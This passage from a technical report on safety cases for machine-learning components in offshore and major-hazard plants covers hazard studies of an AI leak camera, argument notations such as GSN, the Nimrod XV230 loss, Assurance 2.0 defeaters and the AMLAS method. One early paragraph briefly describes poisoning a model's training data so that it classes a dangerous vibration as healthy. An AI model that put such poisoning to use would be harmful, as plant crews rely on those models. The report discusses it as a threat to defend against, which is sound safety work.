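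The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. Chambers notes that one layer, an anomaly detector, might fail together with the navigation model if both were trained on similar data. Without credit for that layer, the estimate only just meets the target. Two other layers, a remote override and an emergency stop button, depend on a human operator. If one distracted person could fail at both, the estimate worsens to one collision in 10,000 years, ten times the frequency the target allows.

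On a platform, a leak camera and a separate model that infers leaks from pressure readings could both miss the same leak. If the company drew the training examples for both from one list of past leaks, neither might respond to a kind of leak that was missing from the list, so they would not be two independent layers of protection. A faulty pressure sensor could likewise give false readings to both a model and the crew member who is supposed to check the model's output.

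Finally, someone may deliberately manipulate the data. An intruder could add false maintenance records before a model's next training run, so that the model learns to class a dangerous vibration pattern as healthy. Small changes to live sensor readings can cause the same error in some models, even when a person would not notice them. Either way, the crew might keep a failing compressor running until it released gas. Intruders threaten conventional control systems too, but a model trained on corrupted data can pass its usual tests, because the attacker needs to change its response to only a few chosen inputs.

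### Working back from the accident

Nobody can list all the inputs that might produce these errors, but the output is far easier to examine. A leak camera, for example, either raises an alert with a time and location or raises none. Analysts can therefore start with the major accidents that the safety case already covers, work back to the decisions that could prevent or cause them, and identify which of those decisions use the component's output. They look for causes inside the model only after that.

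Engineers already have a suitable technique. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through a plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow and pressure. "No flow" in a cooling line, for example, leads the team to ask what could stop the water and what would overheat. For a leak camera, the team could apply words such as "missed", "late" and "wrong location" to the alert, as in this illustration:

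| Guide word | Error in the output | A possible cause | Path to a major accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | No alert for a real leak | Few night-time leaks in the training data | Gas builds up and ignites |
| Late | Alert comes after the gas has spread | Labels that marked faint plumes as "no leak" | The crew isolates the pipe too late |
| Wrong location | Alert names the wrong part of the plant | Someone moved the camera during maintenance | The crew isolates the wrong pipe while the leak continues |
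| False | Alert without a leak | Steam on cold mornings | The crew stops trusting alerts and ignores a real one |

The team then asks what the crew or other equipment does with the alert, what else would reveal the error, and how much time would remain to act. A missed leak is less serious where fixed gas detectors cover the same area and can start a shutdown by themselves. It is much more serious where the company has removed some of those detectors because it now has the camera. An alert that gives the wrong location might be worse than no alert if it sends someone to investigate along a route through the gas.

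This approach also shows where ordinary testing may have gaps. A supplier might report how often its camera detects a leak but not how long detection takes, because the test clips began with fully developed plumes. Filling in the row for "late" would prompt the team to ask for the missing figures. Each row later needs a claim in the safety case and evidence to support it.

### Where the classical studies fall short

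A HAZOP team normally relies on its members' knowledge of what can cause each deviation. Experienced process engineers can name reasons why a pump might stop, but they may not know why a model would mistake a leak for steam. Chambers argues that HAZOP and similar methods suit conventional systems that behave predictably, but miss uncertainty in the algorithm, dependence on training data, deliberate manipulation and gradual drift. Chambers therefore adds guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". In the factory example, "misinterpretation" raises the possibility that the vehicle takes a shiny floor for open space and hits someone.

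Chambers's words mostly describe what goes wrong inside the model, while "missed" and "late" describe what the crew would experience. A team could use both sets, starting with the errors that matter to the plant and then using Chambers's words to look for their causes. The team would need someone who understands the plant and someone who understands the model, as Chambers also intends.

The other classical method is failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), which starts from the ways each part can fail. It does not suit a learned component well, because a camera can miss a leak even when every part of it works as designed. Chambers adds new failure modes to the method, such as contaminated training data, scores each one for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to get a priority number. A vision system that misreads its surroundings scores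 315 (9 × 5 × 7), and an attack on the vehicle's sensor input scores 160 (10 × 2 × 8).

Those numbers look more exact than they are. If the team gave the attack a likelihood of 4 instead of 2, its total would rise to 320, above that of the misreading. The team usually has little basis for choosing between such scores. Markussen and colleagues say that engineers have no agreed method for calculating how likely software is to contain a serious weakness, or how likely the plant is to expose one. The scores may help a team decide what to discuss first, but they cannot replace the risk estimates in a safety case.

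Chambers's proposal is also largely untested. The worksheets are conceptual and leave out hardware faults, and Chambers does not compare their results with those of an ordinary HAZOP on the same vehicle. Chambers calls the methods an initial step suited to simple AI systems, and presents them as personal conclusions that do not necessarily reflect HSE policy. A HAZOP also describes hazards as they were on the day of the study, and Chambers warns that even regular reassessments can miss risks that change in between.

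Even the best guide words won't help if the wrong people are using them. Lootz and colleagues report that Havtil has met developers and managers who were unfamiliar with Norway's requirement for technology qualification, which means showing, against criteria set beforehand, that new technology meets the requirements in its real conditions of use. Projects sometimes brought in the eventual users late, or consulted them mainly about normal operation and not about how the system would perform in an emergency. Projects also often left out the workers' safety delegates. Lootz and colleagues also met developers who knew major hazards well, so the weakness is not universal.

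### HSE's research on process safety

Past accidents so far reveal little about how a learned component can contribute to one. Lootz and colleagues say that the industry has few statistics on AI and has not reported and investigated AI incidents as it does gas leaks and well control incidents. Research could partly fill this gap. HSE says on its AI web page that it has examined how AI interacts with process safety in major-hazard industries, with support from the government's AI Security Institute, but the page gives no findings. HSE's list of its 2026 science publications, updated in July, contains no report on the subject either (HSE, 2026).

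The project may be "Safe Artificial Intelligence for High Hazard Environments", which is listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. HSE's research centre and its partner Emlyn Square won one of 20 grants of up to £200,000 for it.

Emlyn Square has since begun further work for HSE with funding from the same institute. HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals in the process industries and critical infrastructure to complete a survey by 17 April on how they use AI in safety-related decisions. The wider project, ThinkSHARP, will investigate whether people in major-hazard industries perform worse when they leave part of their thinking to AI. HSE lists the project in its work for 2026/27, alongside new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI.

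## Building and challenging the argument

A hazard study produces a list of possible errors, such as a leak camera raising its alarm too late. The company then has to show in the safety case that it has dealt with each of them. Kelly (2003), a safety engineer at the University of York, observed that safety cases often communicate their arguments poorly, and promoted diagrams as a remedy. Engineers now use two main notations for such diagrams.

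### Claims, arguments and evidence

The simpler notation, called claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), has one kind of box for each of those words, with the argument in the middle to connect the evidence to the claim. For a leak camera, with invented figures, the diagram might look like this:

```
CLAIM      The camera detects at least 90% of sizeable gas
           leaks on the process deck within 30 seconds.
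              ^
ARGUMENT   The recorded leaks resemble the leaks that could
           happen in future, in size, place and weather.
              ^
EVIDENCE   The camera detected 57 of 60 recorded leaks
           within 30 seconds.
```

Writers often leave out the middle box because the connection seems obvious to them. But the figure of 57 out of 60 describes past leaks, and it supports a claim about future leaks only if they are like the past ones. Once a writer states that condition, a reviewer can ask where the sixty leaks came from.

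In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found that a published CAE outline for a general-purpose AI system was missing an argument. The outline linked the claim that the system posed no risk of novel cyberattack directly to evidence. A reader could check whether the tests used as evidence had taken place, but would have to guess why passing them ruled out an attack nobody had seen before.

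### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at York developed the other notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). According to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, they first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of how everyday arguments connect facts to conclusions. Their industrial partners needed to show reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with a method for breaking a system's goals into smaller ones. Companies including Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace tried out the early versions. The notation now has a published standard, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

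In GSN a claim is a "goal" and an item of evidence is a "solution". As Adelard, a company that sells software for drawing these diagrams, explains, the writer keeps dividing goals into sub-goals until the available evidence can support each one directly. A "strategy" states how the writer has divided a goal, and a "context" states the conditions under which it applies:

```
GOAL 1      The camera detects at least 90% of sizeable gas
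   |        leaks on the process deck within 30 seconds.
   |        [CONTEXT: visibility of 200 metres or more]
   v
STRATEGY    Argue separately for day and night.
   |
   +--> GOAL 2  It does so by day.
   |       +--> SOLUTION  Detected 40 of 42 recorded leaks.
   |
   +--> GOAL 3  It does so at night.
           +--> SOLUTION  Detected 17 of 18 recorded leaks.
```

The division shows a reviewer that the claim about night-time rests on only 18 leaks, which the total of 57 out of 60 concealed. However, the diagram does not include a reason to treat the recorded leaks as a fair sample. GSN allows the writer to attach a justification but does not require one. A company needs to write out this justification whichever notation it uses.

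### How an offshore case differs

A typical offshore safety case is largely a descriptive report whose chapters follow the headings in the regulations. The chapter on control systems might describe a leak camera and the emergency plan might describe the crew's response, while the fire and explosion study contains the assumption that somebody will know about a leak within 30 seconds. The test results might be in a separate document. All four could be accurate, but nobody may have written down why the test results justify the 30 seconds. For example, the testers may have counted a leak as detected if the camera raised an alarm at any time during a five-minute clip. An assessor would find the mismatch only by comparing the test results with the fire and explosion study.

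Good offshore safety cases contain arguments, but the reader often has to assemble them from several hundred pages. A company could write a page or two of argument for each safety-critical element, with references to the chapters that hold the details. These arguments could not replace the descriptive chapters, because an assessor still needs to know where the camera is mounted and what the pipes in front of it contain.

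### The BIG argument

Neither notation covers what a company should argue. *The BIG Argument*, a 2025 paper from the University of York, gives an outline for safety cases about AI of any kind, from a simple trained component to a general-purpose model. It combines three of the university's existing methods and works from the whole system down to the AI component.

Principles-based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE) is at the top, where the company considers whether the system's benefits, its remaining risks and any limits on people's freedom are distributed fairly among everyone affected. For example, a leak camera may save the company the cost of some patrols, while the crew bears the risk of a missed leak and is filmed throughout the working day.

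To show that the remaining risk is tolerable, the company uses a method for autonomous systems in complex environments (SACE). Engineers describe the setting in which the whole system will work, identify the dangerous situations that could arise there, and decide what each part must do about them. The 30-second limit on detection would come from this process, since it depends on how fast gas builds up and how long the crew needs to isolate a pipe. Engineers then use the third method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), to argue that the trained component meets these requirements.

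"BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument deals with safety alongside other ethical issues, so a company could not justify the camera by the leaks it finds while ignoring that supervisors use the footage to time people's breaks. An integrated argument brings the social, ethical and technical parts together, so an accuracy figure for the model should connect to a particular hazard and to the people who respond to the alarm. A grounded argument builds on long-established practice in safety-critical industries, which includes judging a system in the setting where people will use it.

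*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a humanoid robot to show why the setting matters. In a care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to disable the robot before they start work. A supplier's claim that the robot is "safe" is therefore usable only if it names the setting.

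In theory, a supplier could prepare an argument that covers every setting. One of the three researchers advised on such an analysis for an electric car motor, which a manufacturer might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle only, or in some combination. Covering all these possibilities proved harder than analysing one actual design. A dutyholder should therefore expect to write much of its own argument for a leak camera, even if the supplier has a good one for another site. Companies that use general-purpose models face the same problem on a larger scale, because the developer tests the model before anyone has chosen a use for it. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) applies the BIG argument to such models in safety-critical settings.

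The ethical part of the BIG argument goes beyond what an offshore regulator decides when it accepts a safety case, so a British dutyholder that adopted the whole argument might reasonably assess privacy in a separate document. The lower two levels fit the offshore regime more easily because they begin with major accidents and work down to the equipment.

### The CSIRO templates

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured arguments. The team, mostly from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, sorted the claims, arguments and evidence by type and built reusable templates from them. An "assertion-based" claim states that a system is acceptably safe, or at least as safe as some other system. A "constrained" claim holds only within stated limits, such as a minimum visibility. A "capability-limited"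 claim relies on something the system cannot do, for example that a leak camera cannot close a valve. Evidence may come from sources such as tests, field records, expert judgement or mathematical proof.

They also distinguish five kinds of reasoning, which can help a reviewer because each tends to go wrong in its own way. The examples here apply them to a leak camera:

| Reasoning | Example | What could make it wrong |
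|---|---|---|
| Deductive: the conclusion must follow from the premises | The camera has no connection to the valves, so it cannot close one by mistake | An engineer connects it during a later upgrade |
| Inductive: from observed cases to others | It detected 57 of 60 past leaks, so it will detect most future ones | Future leaks look different |
| Statistical: an estimate with stated uncertainty | With 95 per cent confidence, it misses fewer leaks than the limit allows | Several of the test clips show the same leak |
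| Abductive: to the most likely explanation | False alarms stopped after engineers masked a steam vent, so steam had caused them | The weather turned warm that week |
| Analogical: from a similar system | The same camera has worked for two years on another platform | The other platform has better lighting |

Filling in a template does not guarantee a sound argument. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that evaluates documents. It has policy, testing, control and monitoring layers, and the argument is that the system is safe because each layer meets its own criteria. This follows only if any system that meets those criteria is safe, and the example gives no reason to believe that. The criterion for the testing layer is a pass rate above 95 per cent for fairness and robustness. If a similar criterion were used on a gas platform, a reviewer would want to know which leaks were among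 the failed tests.

The review of the 112 studies is probably more useful to a dutyholder than the templates. Many studies argued that a system was no worse than some alternative without showing that the alternative was safe. Many also did not state how recent, independent or repeatable their evidence was, and at most a tenth connected their claims to monitoring in service. An offshore assessor could check a draft case for these weaknesses. The templates are less well tested, since their case study was a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, which is not a safety-critical application.

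The BIG argument is the better guide to what a dutyholder needs to show because it begins with the platform and its hazards. The CSIRO categories are more helpful for examining a draft one link at a time.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

A company can have a large, carefully structured safety case and still miss the hazard that kills people. This happened before a fatal accident involving a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the accident, described what happened to the oil and gas industry at a conference marking 25 years since the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire.

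On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) recounts that warnings of fire and of smoke or hydraulic mist came on within 90 seconds of the end of air-to-air refuelling. The pilots turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a nearby Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached a pipe at around 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

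BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team produced a safety case for the Nimrod in 2004 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The open hazards included the one that caused the accident.

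Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft did not help write the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. That record was some evidence of safety, but they had no argument that the coming years would resemble the previous 30. There was good reason to doubt that they would, because the aircraft were ageing, the air force was flying them harder than before, and fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had shown that one of the conditions for a fire already existed. A dutyholder would make the same mistake if it relied on an AI model's good record while the plant around the model changed.

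Haddon-Cave also warned that a GSN diagram with "the system is safe" at the top could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He had seen such drawings run to several yards. He drew on Kelly's list of common traps. In one, the diagram includes the goal that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the position is less simple. At Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector made a related complaint that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

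The review recommended that the ministry keep the method, give front-line staff a major role and rename the documents "Risk Cases", because their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The government accepted most of the recommendations, but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later rejected risk cases. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, the current manual for military aircraft, still uses the term "safety case". One chapter covers the pitfalls that the Nimrod case exposed.

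### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the task itself encourages such failures. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson 2016, in circulation since 2011) argues that people asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and it doesn't require dishonesty. For example, an engineer who believes a leak camera works may leave a blurred clip out of its tests as unusable, even though blurred images are all the camera will have in fog.

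Leveson argued in a 2020 talk, summarised in Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), that it is wrong to use hazard analysis to prove that a system is safe. She said engineers should use it during design to find what could go wrong and turn the findings into requirements. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the alternative as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

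Peter Wilkinson, a former HSE offshore regulator, replied to Leveson in detail in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger and says this is why the British and Australian regimes depend on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He also disputes her unsourced statement that offshore oil and other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. He thinks she relied too heavily on the Nimrod safety case, which was badly flawed.

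Wilkinson is right that a regulator can catch weak reasoning that the writers have stopped noticing. But the regulator sees the evidence the company submits, which would not include the blurred clip. Nimrod also had an independent adviser, who did not prevent the outcome.

*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, looks for confirmation bias among assessors. It describes companies that present the same case for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to safety-case assessors, and reports no systematic difference in how the two groups work. This is one person's experience, and it concerns the people who judge a case more than the people who write it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

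A common objection to safety cases is that companies write them only after they have finished the design. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject this objection, though they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. The objection about timing has more force for AI than they allow. Feakins and colleagues complain that many proposed safety cases for advanced AI models begin when the model is ready for release, and rest on the developer's failure to find anything wrong with it. They contrast this with aircraft engines, where engineers argue from the design decisions that made the engine safe as well as from the tests it passed. A dutyholder that buys a finished AI model may find it hard to learn what design decisions its developer made.

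### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is the most developed attempt to deal with confirmation bias inside the safety case. It asks the writers of a case to search for defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim, or the step that supports it, might be wrong. The writers can also put forward a counterclaim, such as "the camera misses most leaks at night", and build the best case they can for it. They record each defeater and their response to it, so that reviewers do not have to start from scratch.

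*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) distinguishes two main kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For example, if a worker smelled gas on the process deck and the camera showed nothing, that would count against the claim that the camera detects nearly all leaks. An undercutting defeater weakens the reason for believing the claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, the supplier might have trained the camera on the same sixty leaks it used for the test.

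Bloomfield and Rushby also want arguments to be mainly deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. "It detected 57 of 60 leaks, so it will probably detect the next one" does not meet that standard. The writer would have to add premises about how closely future leaks resemble the recorded ones, and a reviewer could then challenge those premises. Adding them makes the uncertainty about the next leak explicit but does not remove it.

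The method therefore examines a case from three perspectives, which *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes as positive, negative and residual. The writers build a sound argument, try to defeat it, and then consider the doubts they could not resolve. Somebody has to accept those doubts before the case is complete. The BAE Systems team left many of Nimrod's hazards open, but listing a hazard as open in a log does not mean that a responsible person has decided to accept it. Assurance 2.0 would have required someone to make that decision explicitly.

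### One defeater, worked through

Suppose a dutyholder claims, as in the diagrams, that its camera detects at least 90 per cent of sizeable leaks on the process deck within 30 seconds. A technician reviewing the draft points out that the fixed gas detectors found all sixty leaks in the company's records. The records therefore omit any leaks the detectors missed, which are the ones the company wants the camera to detect.

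This is an undercutting defeater. The camera may well detect the missing leaks, but the sixty recorded leaks are no longer evidence that it does. The team could reply that a leak looks the same on camera whether or not a detector is nearby. That is another claim, however, and it has no evidence yet.

So the team stages 40 controlled releases in places that the fixed detectors cover poorly. The camera detects 31 of them, about 78 per cent, within 30 seconds. The technician's doubt about the reasoning has now led to a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the claim itself is false.

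The footage suggests that a rack of pipes blocking the camera's view caused most of the misses. The camera detected only one of the eight releases behind the rack, but 30 of the 32 in clear view. The team decides to limit the claim to leaks in clear view and to install more fixed detectors behind the rack. Because the team chose this narrower claim to fit the results, it cannot use the same results to test the claim independently. It therefore stages another 40 releases in clear view, and the camera detects 38.

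The team records the original claim, the technician's objection, both trials and the new claim in the safety case. If the team kept only the second trial, which looks better, a later reviewer would not know why the extra detectors matter and might approve their removal.

A planned release on a calm day may not look like gas from a burst joint in a gale, and nobody can safely stage such a leak. The team lists this as a residual doubt, and a named manager accepts it because the fixed detectors can shut down the plant without the camera. If the company later wanted to remove some of those detectors, it would have to reconsider that decision.

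### Putting a number on confidence

A manager who has to sign the case may want to know how confident the writers are. One simple measure is how many of the defeaters they have resolved, written as 9|10 for nine out of ten. But this measure treats all defeaters alike. If the Nimrod team had listed 100 hazards as defeaters and resolved every one except the fuel leak, it would have scored 99|100. A team could also raise its score by adding trivial objections and answering them.

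Another approach assigns a probability to each claim at the bottom of the argument and combines the probabilities. Suppose the top claim needs ten lower claims to be true, and the writers are 95 per cent sure of each. If errors in the ten claims are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If nobody knows how the errors are related, the safe assumption is that the ten 5 per cent doubts add up, so the probability could be as low as 50 per cent. A safety case with hundreds of claims would get a very low figure even if every claim were well supported. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) apply such probabilities only after a case has passed a check of its logic, and consider them most useful for less critical systems and for assessing residual doubts.

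Probabilities can be more helpful when applied to a single item of evidence. Assurance 2.0 uses "confirmation measures" for this. One well-known measure of this type compares the chance of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true with the chance of seeing it if C is false:

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

If a good camera would pass a test 90 per cent of the time, and the clips are so easy that a poor camera would pass 80 per cent of the time, the measure is 0.1 / 1.7, or about 0.06. If harder clips cut the poor camera's pass rate to 10 per cent and leave the good camera's unchanged, the measure rises to 0.8. These probabilities are judgements, and another engineer might choose different ones. But anyone who estimates how often a poor camera would pass has to ask whether the test could have exposed it, a question that people with a confirmation bias tend to skip.

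*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case for an advanced AI model. The researchers doubted that the method could produce an absolute probability for the top claim, but expected it to support useful comparisons. They also set out a way to decide which defeaters to tackle first. Few engineers seem to use the method so far. In a survey the researchers cite, no more than two of 19 practitioners named it as a way of gaining confidence.

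Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA are sceptical of all such calculations. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results when used by working engineers. The inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer, but they needed a controlled experiment or a comparison with past systems to show that their technique worked. A dutyholder should therefore not use a calculated confidence figure as a reason to accept a case that still has a serious unresolved defeater.

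### Whether explicit arguments help reviewers

Experiments are also lacking on the larger question of whether a written-out argument helps people find faults. There is some support for safety cases in general. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review for HSE by the consultants Vectra, which found good support for the view that the regulations had improved the identification and control of hazards. Views on whether they had improved safety culture were mixed. Vectra reviewed the perceived benefits of the whole British regime, in which most cases were descriptive reports, so its findings provide little evidence about CAE or GSN.

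Habli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not settled whether safety cases work or are worth their cost, and say the same of most other safety activities. Practitioners also have doubts. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four criticisms from earlier work, including a lack of guidance on how to build a good argument and poor treatment of uncertainty.

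An experiment to test this would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could take a real safety case, insert a dozen known faults, such as a test that does not match the operating conditions, and write it up both as a conventional report and as an explicit argument with defeaters. Two groups of similarly experienced assessors would each review one version in the same amount of time. The researchers could compare how many faults each group found and how many sound passages it wrongly criticised. They would also need to check whether the diagrams made assessors overconfident, as Haddon-Cave feared.

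Before submitting a case, a dutyholder could plant a few errors in the draft and see whether its own reviewers notice them. If they miss a planted error about the camera's night-time tests, they may have missed real errors too.

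## What the case must show about the learned component

Even with a clear argument structure, the dutyholder must still decide what to claim about a leak camera's trained model and what evidence could support each claim. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for trained components and covers both questions in detail. It divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, model verification and deployment. Each stage has an outline argument in Goal Structuring Notation for the company to complete. The work runs alongside development, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result. The method mainly covers models that engineers train on labelled examples before use, as they would for a leak camera.

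### From the plant to the model

Scoping starts with the safety requirements from the plant's hazard study. The company decides which of them the component must help to meet, and claims that the component does so in the system and surroundings described. The evidence is the list of requirements and the descriptions of the system and its surroundings. The usual weak point is an assumption built into AMLAS that the hazard study gave the component the right requirements. Someone has to defend that assumption elsewhere in the safety case, but plant engineers and model developers may each believe that the other group has done it.

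Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that companies can often keep the learned component's share of the safety task very small. In their example, a car uses AI in adaptive cruise control for smoother driving, but leaves collision avoidance to radar and simple rules. Most of the safety evidence then concerns conventional equipment. This is good advice wherever conventional equipment can do the safety task. It doesn't help when a company buys an AI camera to find leaks that its fixed detectors miss, because nothing else may notice the leaks that the camera also misses. The company then needs evidence about the model itself.

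In the second stage, engineers translate each plant-level requirement into something they can measure. Hawkins and colleagues insist on requirements for both performance, such as how often the model is right, and robustness, meaning how well it copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. For a leak camera, the chain might run as follows:

- **Plant:** the crew knows about at least 90 per cent of sizeable leaks on the process deck within 30 seconds.
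- **Camera system:** it sends an alert for at least 95 per cent of those leaks within 20 seconds. If the crew notices 95 per cent of alerts within the next ten seconds, the overall figure is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent.
- **Model performance:** it recognises at least 95 per cent of test leaks within 15 seconds, with no more than one false alarm a week.
- **Model robustness:** it still does so at night, in visibility down to 200 metres, and with salt over a tenth of the lens.

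At this stage, the case must show that the measurable requirements preserve the intent of the original requirement. Plant experts can review the translation, or engineers can simulate a component that exactly meets the measurable requirements and see whether the plant stays safe.

A safety requirement often loses part of its meaning when it is translated into an accuracy figure for the model. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector with an accuracy requirement of 80 per cent, in a car that acts on the majority result from several consecutive images. Suppose the leak camera does the same with five images. If its errors are independent, at least three of the five will be right 94 per cent of the time. But fog or glare usually affects all five. In the worst case, the model detects four out of five leaks in every image and misses the fifth leak in every image. It is still right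 in 80 per cent of images, but voting does not improve on that figure. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) acknowledges this problem in its own risk calculation, which treats successive results as independent although conditions hardly change between images. A requirement for the camera should therefore specify the proportion of leaks it must detect, not the proportion of images it must classify correctly.

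### Why average accuracy is poor evidence

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. As Hawkins and colleagues point out, a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is in less danger than one that reads it as 70 mph, yet an accuracy score counts each as one error.

Suppose testers show the camera 1,000 recorded leaks, 960 in clear weather and 40 in fog. It detects 950 of the first group and 10 of the second, which gives an overall score of 96 per cent. Fog also grounds the helicopters, so assume that a missed leak in fog does ten times as much harm. For each kind of weather, the expected harm from missed leaks is:

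share of leaks × miss rate × harm per missed leak

In clear weather this comes to 0.96 × 0.0104 × 1, or about 0.01. In fog it is 0.04 × 0.75 × 10, or 0.30. Fog therefore accounts for 97 per cent of the expected harm but only 4 per cent of the score. A developer who halved the misses in clear weather would raise the average and leave the crew in almost the same danger. The company should set a separate requirement for each condition that affects a hazard, and report the results for each.

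### Data and labels

At the third stage of AMLAS, the company claims that its data make it possible to build a safe model and test it, though good data do not guarantee that the model will be safe. The company sets requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then collects three separate sets. Developers train models on the first and compare them on the second. A different team keeps the third, the verification data, away from the developers and fills it with difficult cases meant to make the model fail. The evidence consists of the results of the company's checks on the data and a log of how it gathered them.

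To check completeness, engineers can divide the operating conditions into a grid and count the examples in each cell. Hawkins and colleagues do this for a road-sign reader with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Engineers might find that the data include no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Most companies could not fill every cell, so they have to explain why the empty ones do not matter. The choice of grid is usually the weak point, because even a full grid would omit scaffolding if nobody had thought to include it as a condition. Totals can also hide poor balance. In the data for one model that detected acute kidney failure, 93.6 per cent of the patients were men.

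Labels need their own check, because a model can score well by agreeing with wrong labels. In one study of eye disease that Hawkins and colleagues cite, researchers first took the majority vote of three specialists as the correct answer. When the specialists discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label, the same model's errors fell by 30 per cent. Three people watching a video of a gas leak might all miss the first faint wisps, so the best labels for a leak camera would come from staged releases, where a valve records when the gas started to flow.

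Simulated images can fill gaps that would be dangerous or expensive to fill with real ones. The company then has to show that the differences between the simulation and the plant do not affect the result.

### Training and testing the model

In the fourth stage, developers train several candidate models and choose one. They claim that their approach was suitable and that the chosen model meets the requirements on the second set of data. They support this with the test results and a log explaining their decisions, such as where they set the alarm threshold. Developers often weaken this evidence by testing repeatedly on the same data. Suppose they test 20 models on the same 100 leaks, and each model has a true detection rate of 90 per cent. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best score will typically be about 95 per cent, but the extra five points are due to luck and will not recur on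 the platform.

In the fifth stage, model verification, people who did not develop the model test it against every safety requirement, using data the developers have never seen. The evidence includes the test results and a log showing how the company kept this data separate. The test equipment may differ from the plant's, so AMLAS requires an argument that the two are close enough, but leaves the company to work out how to make it.

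Robustness tests show how far conditions can worsen before the model fails. Testers can blur parts of each image to imitate dirt on the lens and increase the blur until the model misses its target. If that happens with 15 per cent of the lens covered, the company can use that figure to decide how often to clean it. The result does not cover a dirty lens in fog unless the testers try both together.

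Explanation methods try to show what a model's answer depended on, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected its score. They are good at exposing shortcuts. If the highlighted area is the orange barrier that engineers put up for every staged release, the model may have learned to recognise the barrier instead of the release. But even when the model highlights a sensible area, that is weak evidence that its next answer will be right. Hawkins and colleagues suggest testing explanations on the people who will use them. For example, testers could give eye specialists a model's map of a retina without its diagnosis and see whether the specialists can interpret it.

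Engineers also have to check whether the model's confidence scores match how often it is right. Out of 100 alerts with scores near 0.9, about 90 should be real leaks. They should check this separately for night, fog and other conditions, because overconfidence in one can cancel out excessive caution in another in the combined results. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) links such estimates to the claims in a safety argument for automated parking. The links are only as reliable as the scores, which nobody can check for conditions that are missing from the data.

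Formal analysis tries to prove a property for a whole range of inputs at once. A common example is that small changes to an image x₀ never change the model's answer:

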